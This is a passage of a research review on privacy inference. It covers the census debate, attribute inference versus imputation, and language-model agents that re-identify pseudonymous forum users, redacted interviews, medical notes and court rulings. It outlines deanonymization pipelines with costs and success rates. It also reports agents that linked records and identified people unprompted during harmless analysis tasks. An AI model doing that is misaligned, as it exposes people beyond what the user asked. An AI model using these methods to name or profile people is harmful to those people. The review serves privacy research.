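This question was central to a dispute over the 2020 US census. Kenny and colleagues used census data to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their surnames and where they lived. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private data as with data protected by the older method, and the researchers concluded that the new method might not provide universal privacy protection. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), who included three of the four inventors of differential privacy, replied that treating such predictions as privacy violations was to "define science to be a privacy attack". They pointed out that the prediction for a voter changes if she moves or changes her name, because it reflects how surnames and neighbourhoods relate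 to ethnicity in general.

The result was not evidence of a leak, because a voter who had never filled in a census form would have received much the same prediction. But the equal accuracy doesn't prove that respondents were safe either. Whether they were safe depends on the mathematical guarantee and its value of ε.

Research on attacks against trained models has had a similar problem. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker typically knows most of a person's record and uses a model trained on that record to deduce the missing value. Statisticians have long used similar records to fill in missing values without such a model, which they call imputation. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) tested whether the attacks did any better than imputation.

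The researchers used 925,128 Texas hospital records and about 1.7 million census records, and trained each model on 50,000 of them. They first reran several published attacks that work by querying the model. In three of four tests, three of the attacks did no better than always guessing the most common value. For race in the census data, that guess was right 78 percent of the time, while two of the attacks were right 6 percent of the time. An improved attack consistently beat this guess, but it partly relied on imputation and was only about as accurate as imputation alone.

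Average accuracy can hide the risk to minorities, so each attacker also picked, out of 10,000 patients, the 100 it judged most likely to be Hispanic. About 28 percent of the patients were Hispanic. The table shows the percentage of each attacker's picks that were correct, for attackers who held different numbers of similar records. Both attacks on the model also use imputation.

| Attacker's own records | Imputation, no model | Querying the model | Reading the model's internal activity |
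|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

Access to the model added almost nothing when an attacker had plenty of outside data, but it helped a lot when the attacker had little and could read the activity of individual neurons. The gains were even larger in the census data, where an attacker with 500 records identified Asian people with 85 percent precision, compared with 25 percent for imputation. That gap may be partly due to a poor baseline, since imputation reached 55 percent with only 50 records.

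Even the successful attacks seem to have exploited general patterns. Jayaraman and Evans found that the attack on the model's internals identified about 39 Hispanic patients per run whom imputation missed. After they removed these patients and retrained the model, the attack still identified about 23 of them. Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 did not noticeably reduce the attack's precision either. By the D and D′ test, most of these inferences did not come from the patients' own records. But the model revealed facts about the hospital population that an outsider might have had no other way to learn.

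### Predictive privacy

People may care little whether a damaging prediction about them came from their own record or from other people's. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) builds a theory of privacy on this point. It says that someone violates your predictive privacy if they use data on many other people to predict sensitive information about you, against your will or without your knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. This can apply even if the other people's data is anonymous or the prediction is wrong.

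One of his examples is American retailers that tried to identify pregnant customers. A model trained on shoppers who eventually bought baby products learned what they had bought earlier in pregnancy. It could then flag other customers as likely pregnant, including some who had told nobody. Removing any one past shopper would barely change these predictions, so the data could pass the D and D′ test even though the flagged customers lost control of a very private fact.

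Mühlhoff also argues that such predictions cross a "prediction gap". A statistic gives probabilities for a population, but a firm that treats one customer as pregnant is betting on a single outcome. A later article, also called *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023), applies this to smoking. Smoking correlates with cancer in population data, but he argues that anyone who concludes from this that a smoker named Alice is more likely to get cancer is already making a bet about an individual. Bun and colleagues use almost the same case, a 40-year-old smoker called Mr. S, to argue that no violation occurs.

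Mühlhoff's argument about the prediction gap is weaker than his argument about consent, because an insurer can charge Alice for a higher risk without assuming that she will fall ill. The consent argument is that if a minority of Facebook users state their sexual orientation, the company can train a model on them and apply it to everyone else, including people who deliberately left that field blank. Those people can't prevent this by withholding their data. Jayaraman and Evans acknowledge the same difficulty, and think the only remedies are to limit access to the model and what it discloses. Mühlhoff concedes that bank staff judged applicants by stereotypes long before AI, but a model makes it possible to do this to millions of people at almost no extra cost.

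Mühlhoff goes further in his essay *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, calling predictive privacy and differential privacy "antagonists". He argues that promises of anonymity make people more willing to supply training data, but he does not measure this effect.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The D and D′ test shows whether a release exposed the people in the data, not whether anyone should act on a prediction. Acs and colleagues keep these questions separate by testing the source of an inference and leaving an ethics committee to decide whether a harmful group inference should stop a release. The EDPB draft also allows for both questions, because the bank's risk rating of the applicant is personal data even if the loan records are not. The two sides do disagree about whether the law should restrict building predictive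 models from anonymous data, as Mühlhoff wants.

### The baseline for a claim of inference

A success rate for an inference means little without a baseline, and the right baseline depends on the claim. To show that a release helped an attacker, a researcher should compare the result with the best prediction the same attacker could make without the release. If the claim is that a person's own record leaked, the researcher should compare the result with what the attacker could infer from a release made without that record. For a large model, this would mean retraining for each person, which is rarely practical, but the researcher can instead test the attack on similar people who were never in the data.

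Jayaraman and Evans report both comparisons for the hospital model they trained with differential privacy. An attacker with 50 outside records identified Hispanic patients with 46 percent precision by reading the model's internals, compared with 24 percent by imputation, so access to the model added 22 points. In a test with 5,000 outside records, precision was 49 percent for patients in the training data and 48 percent for patients outside it, so the patients' own records added about one point, which is within the margin of error.

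The claim also has to include the attacker's outside knowledge. A precision of 50 percent is about twice that of imputation with 50 records, but lower than that of imputation with 5,000.

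## Can language models name the person behind an anonymised text?

The Netflix attack compared tables in which every record listed films, ratings and dates. Forum posts, interviews and medical notes lack that structure, but they contain clues such as an employer, a home town or an unusual hobby. Until recently, someone had to collect these clues and check them against public sources, which could take hours per person. That effort was the main protection for most people who wrote under a pseudonym, but language models can now do the same work in minutes.

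### The owners of Hacker News accounts

Researchers can check whether a model has named the right person only if they know who that person is, and for truly anonymous accounts they usually don't. Lermen and colleagues therefore started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, who linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their public biographies. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed details that lead directly to the user, such as personal websites, usernames and the user's software projects. It kept universities, hobbies, approximate ages and the names of colleagues. An agent with web access then tried to name the user from the summary.

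The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for almost all the others. That is a recall of 67 percent at 90 percent precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

These people were easy to identify because they had published their names next to their posts and so had little reason to be vague about where they worked or what they had built. Deleting the most obvious identifiers afterwards doesn't make their posts as guarded as those of someone trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. Their two smaller tests on Reddit forums show that success depends heavily on what people write about. The agent named 13 of 25 people who posted in academic forums, with 72 percent precision, but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for comments on their CVs in a forum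 for software engineers, with 90 percent precision. Once the direct identifiers were gone, many of the engineers' posts were general discussion of their work that could have come from thousands of people.

### Four stages

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study, because nobody can tell how much of its success is due to the model and how much to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a system that looks for the target in a fixed list of candidates. It works in four stages:

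1. Extract. A language model reads a person's posts and reduces them to a short list of facts, such as profession, city, hobbies and strong opinions.
2. Search. A program converts each list into an embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and picks out the candidates closest to the target.
3. Reason. A language model compares the target with this shortlist and chooses the likeliest match. In some tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
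4. Calibrate. Each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the attacker keeps only those above a threshold.

The Netflix attack also used a search and a threshold, but it needed data already arranged in columns and could only return the highest-scoring record as a match.

The researchers tested the system in three ways. In the first test, it started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The other two tests needed no public link between accounts, because the researchers split single Reddit accounts in half and treated the halves as two people. One test separated what 9,781 users wrote in the main film forum from what they wrote in five smaller ones. The other separated 5,000 users' earlier comments from their later ones, with a year between them, and placed the later halves among 10,000 candidates.

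The table shows recall in percent. The comparison method is an adaptation of the Netflix attack.

| Test | Netflix-style method at 99% precision | Language models at 90% precision | Language models at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 0.1 | 54.2 | 45.1 |
| Between Reddit film forums | 0 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| Earlier to later Reddit comments | 0.2 | 67.3 | 38.4 |

Reasoning accounted for most of the gain in the first test. With the search stage alone, recall at 99 percent precision was 4.4 percent. In the third test, the right candidate was on the shortlist only about 80 percent of the time, so the later stages could identify the right person in at most that share of cases.

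The film result is so much lower because the system had mostly film opinions to work with, and nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both halves. Recall at 90 percent precision was 3.1 percent for those users and 48.1 percent for users who had mentioned ten or more films in both halves. How much someone has written on overlapping subjects seems to matter at least as much as the attacker's method.

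The near-zero figures for the Netflix-style method slightly understate what it can do. It was designed for ratings that people had entered as numbers, and in the film test a model had to guess the ratings from the tone of people's comments. But most personal writing is unstructured text like those comments, and the older method can't do much with it.

Splitting one account in two avoids relying on people who don't mind being found, but it makes the task easier in another way, because the same person wrote both halves under one username, for the same audience and with the same habits. A person who opens a second account to discuss an illness or an employer may write about quite different things there.

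### Larger pools of candidates

A real attacker might have to search millions of accounts. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 percent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a straight line to results from six pool sizes, where N is the number of candidates:

recall (in percent) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

Recall therefore falls by about 9 percentage points with every tenfold increase in candidates. The line gives 45 percent recall for a million candidates and 27 percent for 100 million. A similar line for the earlier and later Reddit comments gives about 35 percent for a million candidates.

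The decline was measured up to 89,000, but the rest is a straight-line forecast on a logarithmic scale and should be read with caution. In Rocher and colleagues' worked example, the same kind of forecast gave 61 percent, while their own formula gave 21 percent. Lermen and colleagues' curve may not bend in the same way, but nothing in their data rules out such a bend.

The figures at 99 percent precision are also less stable than they look. The system correctly identified about 445 of 987 targets (45.1 percent recall), so at that precision it can have made only four or five mistakes. One or two more would move the threshold noticeably. In the test of different pool sizes, recall at the same precision with all 89,000 candidates was 33.0 percent instead of 45.1.

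### Anthropic's redacted interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, after redacting some details. An AI interviewer had conducted the interviews and had asked the 125 scientists who took part to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the scientists appeared to discuss published work. An agent with web access searched for publications matching their descriptions and found the right one for 6 of the 24. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities to those authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

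These interviews have no answer key, so Li checked by hand the seven matches that the agent had rated as very likely, comparing the methods, timeline and make-up of the team in each publication with the transcript. Six matches held up. The seventh scientist seemed to be describing work that had not yet been published, so a later search might well succeed.

Lermen and colleagues then tested their agent on transcripts of 33 scientists talking about past research. It named 11 of them. The team judged 9 of the names to be right and rejected the other two because the transcripts contradicted the profiles of the people named. Lermen warns that this count rests on manual checking. Ko and colleagues also identified 6 scientists. None of the three teams published names, so outsiders can't tell how far their lists overlap.

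Six out of 24 and 9 out of 33 are high rates, but they leave out the scientists who hadn't described any findable work. Out of all 125 scientists, 6 is about 5 percent and 9 is about 7 percent.

The largest attempt, *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026), covered all 1,250 interviews. The first pass produced a confident answer for 124 of them, but in 60 of those cases the agent had merely found Anthropic's dataset online. Wen and Li ran the promising cases up to four times and accepted a name only if it came up in at least three of the four runs, which left 43 people, or 3.4 percent. Repetition filters out names that the agent hits on by chance, but not mistakes that it makes every time.

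A correct match could harm the person identified. According to Li, some scientists had admitted to doubts about their technical skills, criticised collaborators, or described uses of AI that might break an employer's or journal's rules. Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had consented to publication of the raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the interviewer had assured participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed to you".

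Ko and colleagues could check the agent's answers on one small set of real conversations. They selected 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, which had at most 12 possible users, and masked names, email addresses and file paths. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of some career events. For most of the other conversations, it only narrowed the search to a broad set of people.

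### A test with an answer key

To get around the missing answers, Wen and Li created fictional interviews with 822 real people. These people had answered questions under their own names on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum for that purpose, and had linked to web pages about themselves. A language model collected facts from those pages and used them to write an interview with each person about AI at work, modelled on Anthropic's interviews. The researchers then removed all personal names, the names of companies the speaker had founded, and the titles of the speaker's works. About half of the collected facts remained in the interviews in some form.

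Thirty people tried to tell the real interviews from the synthetic ones in a mixture of 50 each, and they were right 49.3 percent of the time, no better than chance.

Wen and Li tested 15 configurations of models, some without web access, and blocked search results from r/IAmA itself. The best five each named between 47.0 and 48.3 percent of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run without a provider monitoring their use. Older models did far worse. On a sample of 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42 percent of the people even with web access, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95 percent at its highest reasoning setting.

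The agents had the most trouble finding the person on the web. Even in the best configuration, the right name appeared in the search results for only 53.3 percent of the interviews. When it did appear, the agents picked it out 91.2 percent of the time.

An agent could propose several candidates for one interview, so most of the proposals were wrong. For the six strongest configurations with web access, precision over all candidates was between 18 and 45 percent. But the agent also labelled each candidate with its confidence, and precision among those labelled "high" or "very high" was between 89 and 97 percent. An attacker can therefore use the labels to discard most of the wrong candidates without checking them.

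That shortcut does not work for every model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence in a candidate as "high", it was right only 44 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for "very high". DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without web access, and the precision of its "very high" answers dropped from 99 to 55 percent. An attacker has to test a model on cases with known answers before trusting its confidence labels.

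Counting only confident answers, the configurations named on average 51 percent of the professors but 6 percent of the actors. A professor's university, field and publications are indexed online, and few other people share the combination, whereas an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

Some of the success came from what the models had memorised in training. Without web access, three open-weight models still named between 15 and 28 percent of the people. In nearly half of their correct answers with web access, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash had searched for the person's name before, or at the same time as, it first appeared in the results. When Wen and Li reran the models on those interviews without web access, both still got about 80 percent right, compared with only 25 and 18 percent for the people whose names had first appeared in the search results.

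The headline figure is limited evidence about ordinary people, because journalists, film-makers, company founders and professors made up about half of the sample, and people who invite questions from the public tend to have more written about them than most. A model can't have memorised anything about someone who never appeared in its training data. Wen and Li warn against treating their results as a rate for the whole population.

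Memorisation could also explain some of Lermen and colleagues' results, because Hacker News and Reddit posts are probably in most models' training data. They argue that memory can't be the whole explanation, since their results improved when the models reasoned for longer. That is fair, but the improvement does not show how large a part memory played, and longer reasoning might also help a model use what it remembers.

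### Identification as a by-product

In all of these tests, someone told the model to find a person. Ko and colleagues also wanted to know whether models would do this without being asked. They first checked that agents could do the matching by having them repeat the Netflix attack.

Each of three rounds used a sample of 1,000 subscribers from the Netflix data. The agent received a few of one subscriber's ratings, with about half of them changed by one star and the dates shifted by up to 21 days. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2 percent of the time. The classical method found it 56.0 percent of the time when it allowed dates to be off by 14 days and 60.2 percent when it allowed 21 days, which is the fairer comparison because the dates had been shifted by up to that much. Claude 4.5 found it 53.3 percent of the time, and its results varied widely between rounds. With eight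 ratings, both models and the classical method reached at least 97 percent.

The agents did not always outperform a method from 2008, and their task was easier. The original attackers had to search far more records and allow for the possibility that the target was not among them. The larger change is that the attack no longer requires an expert.

For the main experiment, Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink. Each case has two tables of ten records, one with identified people and one with anonymous people. Exactly one person is in both. The tables share five fields, and rare values in two of them reveal the match. The researchers made 60 such pairs and used each with three kinds of request to an agent. The first is a harmless question, such as whether customers who write product reviews spend more. The second is an instruction to find anyone who is in both tables, and the third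 is an instruction to find a particular customer in the anonymous table.

The table shows how often, in percent, the agent identified the person who was in both.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40 | 13 | 77 |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48 | 85 | 92 |
| Find a particular customer | 72 | 85 | 98 |

The result in the first row is surprising, but the study's design partly explains it. The researchers made sure that neither table alone could answer the question, and the most obvious way to use two tables together is to match their rows. The agents did this more to be thorough than to pry. Each table had only ten rows, so the match was also much easier to spot than it would be in a company's real files.

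Even so, GPT-5 completed most of the same harmless tasks while identifying far fewer people, so the matching was often unnecessary. An analyst who only wanted a statistic about customers could unexpectedly get output that links a named person to their anonymous reviews. Instructing the models not to link records reduced the identification rate on harmless tasks to 7 percent or less in all three, but it also made their work somewhat worse.

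### Medical notes and court decisions

Unlike people who post online or give interviews, the people described in doctors' notes and court judgments had little choice about being written about. Institutions have long removed names from these documents before sharing them.

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of a large New York hospital and ran them through standard software that removes the identifiers on the American safe harbour list. They then trained a small language model to predict, from the remaining text, the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, as well as the year and month of the note. It got the sex right more than 99.7 percent of the time. It predicted the borough almost as well from the de-identified notes as from the originals, scoring 78 on the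 de-identified notes and 83 on the originals, where guessing scores 50.

The attacker in this study looks up the six predicted facts in a list of all the patients and picks someone at random from those who match. This finds the right patient at most 0.34 percent of the time, about 37 times the 0.0091 percent achieved by the best strategy based on guessing the most common values.

The attack succeeded on only 0.34 percent of notes, about one in 300, and few attackers would have a hospital's full patient list. But the method could not have scored much higher, because six facts this coarse allow only 5,760 combinations. If the list held all 170,283 patients, about 30 of them would share each combination, and even perfect predictions would lead to the right patient only around 3 percent of the time. The attacker in the study also ignores everything distinctive in the note, such as a rare disease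 or an accident that made the local news, which an agent with web access would look for. The result therefore shows that the text still contains information about identity, but not how many patients a determined attacker could name.

Jiang and colleagues apply their rate to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. This assumes an attacker could match each city resident against a list about as short as this hospital's.

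Software that removes identifiers also misses some of them. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that a language model given instructions tailored to one institution found identifiers that both the software and the reference answers used to grade it had missed. If the reference answers are incomplete, the software's published accuracy is too high.

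How much of a masked court decision an attacker can restore depends almost entirely on what information the attacker already has. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had masked the identifying passages by hand. Its system looks up related documents and has a small language model fill in the masked passages one by one, so that each answer can help with the next. With background material such as case summaries and legal reports, the system restored 5 to 8 percent of direct identifiers, such as names, and 11 to 16 percent of indirect ones, such as places and dates.

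When the background material included the original judgments, the system restored up to 81.5 percent of the direct identifiers. But someone who has the originals only needs to match the anonymised text to the right one, so the lower figures obtained without them better reflect an outsider's situation. Even those may be too high, because some of the background articles were summaries that another model had written from the original cases. However, the model tested was very small and could not search the live web, which may have lowered the figures.

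*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) reports that a 2023 test on Swiss court rulings found a low risk of identification where the courts had anonymised the rulings well, though the researchers who ran it expected this might change. Lermen and colleagues add that the models in that test did well on Wikipedia pages and struggled only with the rulings. Most litigants are not in Wikipedia, so the difference may again depend on how much the models' training data included about the people concerned. The test predates the agents in the studies above, so an agent might do better with the same rulings.

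### Writing style

Writing style can also identify a person. Researchers in stylometry, the measurement of writing style, count features such as common function words and sentence structures, which writers rarely control. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) gives an LLM agent such measurements. It distinguishes between choosing the most likely author from a list of candidates and deciding whether a given person wrote a text. The first task is the one facing an attacker with a list of suspects, such as an employer who wants to know which member of staff wrote an anonymous complaint.

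Established tests of authorship identification cover few writers. Lermen and colleagues report that one long-running series of competitions, in which programs decide whether two texts have the same author, uses about 100. Their own system handles 10,000 people or more because it relies mainly on the content of people's writing. Researchers in stylometry, the study of writing style, try to cancel out the effect of subject matter, but it is the best evidence an attacker has.

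Writing style and biographical facts can support each other as evidence. In one of the Anthropic interviews, Ko and colleagues' agent noticed that a scientist had described their approach to research in almost the same words as on a public profile, then used the scientist's role in the project to confirm the match. It is still unclear how much style would add to a large-scale attack. Someone who removes every fact about their life from a post but keeps their usual phrasing has probably removed most of the risk of being identified, unless only a few people could have written it.

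### When most people can't be found

Nearly all of these experiments favour the attacker by assuming that the right answer exists and can be found. All 338 Hacker News users had LinkedIn profiles, and everyone in Wen and Li's interviews had web pages about them. Many real accounts belong to people who have almost nothing written about them on the web. An agent can't identify these people, but it can still wrongly name someone else.

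Suppose that an attacker runs the Hacker News agent on 1,000 accounts and only 100 of them have an owner who can be found. Assume that the agent names 67 percent of those 100 correctly, as in the experiment. In the experiment it also gave a wrong name for 25 of 338 people, or 7.4 percent. Assume that this rate applies to every account, whether or not its owner can be found. Then

correct names = 100 × 0.67 = 67

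wrong names for people who can't be found = 900 × 0.074 ≈ 67

wrong names for people who can be found = 100 × 0.074 ≈ 7

The attacker gets 67 names right and about 74 wrong, so precision falls from 90 percent to 48 percent, although the agent is as good as before.

Lermen and colleagues give the general formula. If π is the share of targets who can be found, R the recall among them, W the rate of wrong names among them, and U the rate of wrong names among everyone else, then

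precision = πR / [πR + πW + (1 − π)U]

The weakest assumption in the example is that U equals W. Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more mistakes on ordinary accounts than on their test accounts. But if the target can't be found, there is no right answer for the agent to give. When the agent failed to find the right person in the Hacker News experiment, it gave a wrong name in 25 cases and no name in 86, so about 23 percent of its failures were wrong names. At that rate, the attacker would get about 200 wrong names from the 900, and precision would be about 24 percent. However, people who can't be found may write posts with so little in them that the agent gives up more often, which would make U smaller.

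The 67 percent recall is also optimistic, because it was measured on people who weren't trying to hide their identities. If recall were 30 percent and wrong names came up at the original rate, the attacker would have 30 right names and 74 wrong ones.

Wrong names can also do harm, because they usually belong to real people. In Wen and Li's experiments, when the right person was in the search results but the agent settled on a different answer, it named another specific individual 81.6 percent of the time. A stalker or a secret police force might act on such a name without confirming it.

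A careful attacker can accept only the most certain matches. Lermen and colleagues examined this using a set of earlier and later Reddit comments, after adding 5,000 people who had no match among the candidates. They estimated that a version of their system could maintain 90 percent precision and still find about 9 percent of the people who had a match, even if only one target in 10,000 had one.

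The data can't support that estimate. For precision to stay at 90 percent with so few real matches, the system could give a wrong name to only about one in a million people without a match. Even if a test on 5,000 such people produced no wrong names, the true error rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000, which would put precision below 2 percent.

The result holds up much better when the odds are less extreme. If one account in ten has a findable owner, as in the example, the same strict threshold would give the attacker about 9 right names out of 1,000 accounts and probably no more than one or two wrong ones, even at that higher error rate. This assumes that a person's two real accounts resemble each other as closely as two halves of one Reddit history do.

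## What can models infer about a person from ordinary text and images?

A model may be able to work out an account owner's age, income, health or home town from their posts, even if no agent can find out who the owner is. This is called attribute inference. For example, a platform that decides from someone's posts that they are short of money can show that account adverts for loans without knowing whose it is.

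Many people who write under a pseudonym try only to avoid being named. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 profiled 250 very active Reddit users and produced an average of 86 facts about each. Users who wrote about sensitive matters tended to avoid identifying details, while those who were open about their identity revealed fewer sensitive facts. Leaving out identifying details makes a person harder to name, but a model can still infer sensitive facts from what they write.

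### One post, cue by cue

Suppose someone posts this in a quiz team's forum: "Sorry I missed Tuesday. Awake at four again, and so hot I had the window open in January. My daughter leaves for university in the autumn and I keep crying at adverts."

The post states neither an age nor a health condition. Say that 5 percent of the forum's users are going through the menopause, and a model has to estimate whether this writer is one of them. Each cue multiplies the odds by how much likelier it is to come from such a person than from anyone else. A daughter about to start university suggests a parent in their late forties or fifties, so that cue might be six times likelier:

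new odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 6 ≈ 0.316

new probability = 0.316 / 1.316 ≈ 24 percent

The table continues the calculation. All the ratios are invented.

| Cue | Times likelier | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter about to start university | 6 | 24% |
| Window open in January | 5 | 61% |
| Awake at four again | 1.5 | 70% |
| Crying at adverts | 2 | 83% |

No single cue would have raised the probability above 24 percent. Waking at four adds little because the hot night already explains it, and giving it a larger ratio would count the same evidence twice. At 83 percent, about one such guess in six is wrong, and the writer could be a father whose medication makes him sweat.

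A language model has learned many such associations from its training text, though it doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested this by giving GPT-4 a few census fields for each of 1,000 foreign-born residents of New York and asking it to predict another field. GPT-4 was clearly more accurate than a method that always guesses the most common value. For place of birth, income and sex, it nearly matched programs trained on about 100,000 such records.

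A model can sometimes infer where someone lives from a single cue. In another example from Staab and colleagues, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the commuter lives in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

More often the cues are scattered over many posts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on GPT-4o that cites the posts behind each inference. For one fictional user, it inferred a low income from remarks about budgeting, part-time work and studying. When the researchers deleted the cited posts, the estimate rose to medium, but deleting the same number of random posts left it at low. For real Reddit users, the cited posts were typically about 3 percent of everything the person had written. But in a test on 30 users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, it was still right 73 percent of the time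 after the cited posts were deleted, because people's other posts often contain the same clues.

### From Facebook likes to Reddit comments

Researchers were inferring private traits from online behaviour long before language models could. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel condensed 55,814 different Facebook Likes from 58,466 American volunteers into 100 broad patterns of taste, then fitted a simple statistical model to predict each trait.

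The model scored 88 percent at telling gay men from straight men, which means that, given one of each, it rates the gay man as more likely to be gay 88 percent of the time. Chance is 50 percent. On the same measure, it scored 95 percent for distinguishing African Americans from white Americans, 85 percent for Democrats and Republicans, and 60 percent for whether a person's parents had stayed together. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) misreports the party and race figures as the share of people classified correctly. That share can be very different from the study's measure. Only 4.3 percent of the men in the study counted as gay, so a program that called every man straight would have been right 95.7 percent of the time, even though it could not tell gay men from straight men.

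Few of the predictions relied on obvious evidence. For example, fewer than 5 percent of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model mostly used weaker signals, such as liking Britney Spears.

Income was harder to predict. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in income. Demographic facts would have explained some of that, but the Facebook data explained a further 6 to 16 percent of the variation beyond what those facts did.

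These methods needed thousands of people with known traits to train on, and a separate model for each trait. Staab and colleagues showed that an off-the-shelf language model can infer such traits without either. They asked nine models to infer eight attributes from 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2 percent of the time. The smallest model, Llama-2 7B, scored 51 percent.

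The researchers estimate that GPT-4 was about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than a human reader. Their own labelling took about 112 hours. GPT-4 took 5 to 20 seconds per profile, while a person took a few minutes. Much of the speed-up comes from running many copies at once.

GPT-4's 85 percent accuracy figure has two weaknesses. First, the researchers labeled the Reddit profiles by reading them, without asking the users, so a "correct" answer is one that agrees with a careful human reader. If a post misleads both the reader and the model, the model's answer counts as correct. Second, the labels cover only what a reader could infer with reasonable certainty. Eight attributes for 520 people would make 4,160 labels, but the test used 1,066, and the 85 percent applies only to that quarter.

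Another test in the same paper avoids both problems. GPT-4 inferred gender from 100 tweets by each of 1,900 people with known genders, half of them women, and was right 90.2 percent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, and the best specialised program in an earlier competition on similar data scored 82.2 percent.

### Agents and newer models

Du and colleagues split the work of profiling a Twitter user among four agents that plan, collect posts, extract facts and resolve contradictions. With GPT-4, a profile took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, compared with roughly an hour for a human profiler.

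The scoring used SynthPAI, a set of comments that a language model wrote to fit the assigned profiles of 300 fictional people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers next to Staab and colleagues' results on real Reddit profiles.

| Attribute | GPT-4, real profiles | GPT-5, fictional people, one prompt | GPT-5, fictional people, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
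| Relationship status | 91.5 | 81.5 | 92.5 |
| Location | 86.2 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Age | 78.3 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Education | 67.8 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| Income | 62.5 | 68.4 | 78.9 |

Income has the lowest score in every column, and education and age are also relatively hard to infer. Simple guessing would do much worse on most of these attributes. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reports that random guesses score about 14 percent across all eight attributes on SynthPAI. For age alone, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that always guessing the median comes within five years of the truth for 24 percent of the fictional authors.

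Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model. Using Staab and colleagues' method on SynthPAI, GPT-4o scored 70.6 percent in *Stop Tracking Me!* but 88.7 percent in Khan and colleagues' test. The second test used a filtered set of 700 labels and marked more generously, such as by accepting the right country when the label was a city. This 18-point gap from selection and marking is larger than most of the differences between models. In *Stop Tracking Me!*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.5 percent on the same data, about 3 points below GPT-4o.

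Using fictional people raises another doubt. SynthPAI contains about 26 short comments per fictional person, while the real Reddit users whom Du and colleagues profiled averaged 857 posts and comments. A language model also wrote the clues in SynthPAI's comments, and another language model might find them unusually easy to spot.

Khan and colleagues partly answered this by testing 208 real Reddit users who had displayed their age and sex next to their usernames, after deleting comments that stated either. On the 143 users whom all three methods could profile, GPT-4o with a single prompt got 94.8 percent of ages and sexes right, Khan and colleagues' own system 85.3 percent, and Du and colleagues' agents 82.2 percent. So GPT-4o could infer these two attributes from real histories, and the more elaborate systems did worse than a single prompt. The agents also failed to finish the profiles of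 64 of the 208 users, mostly those with the longest histories. The marking was again generous, and a guess at sex alone would be right at least half the time.

### Chat histories

People tell chatbots things they would not post in public. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information.

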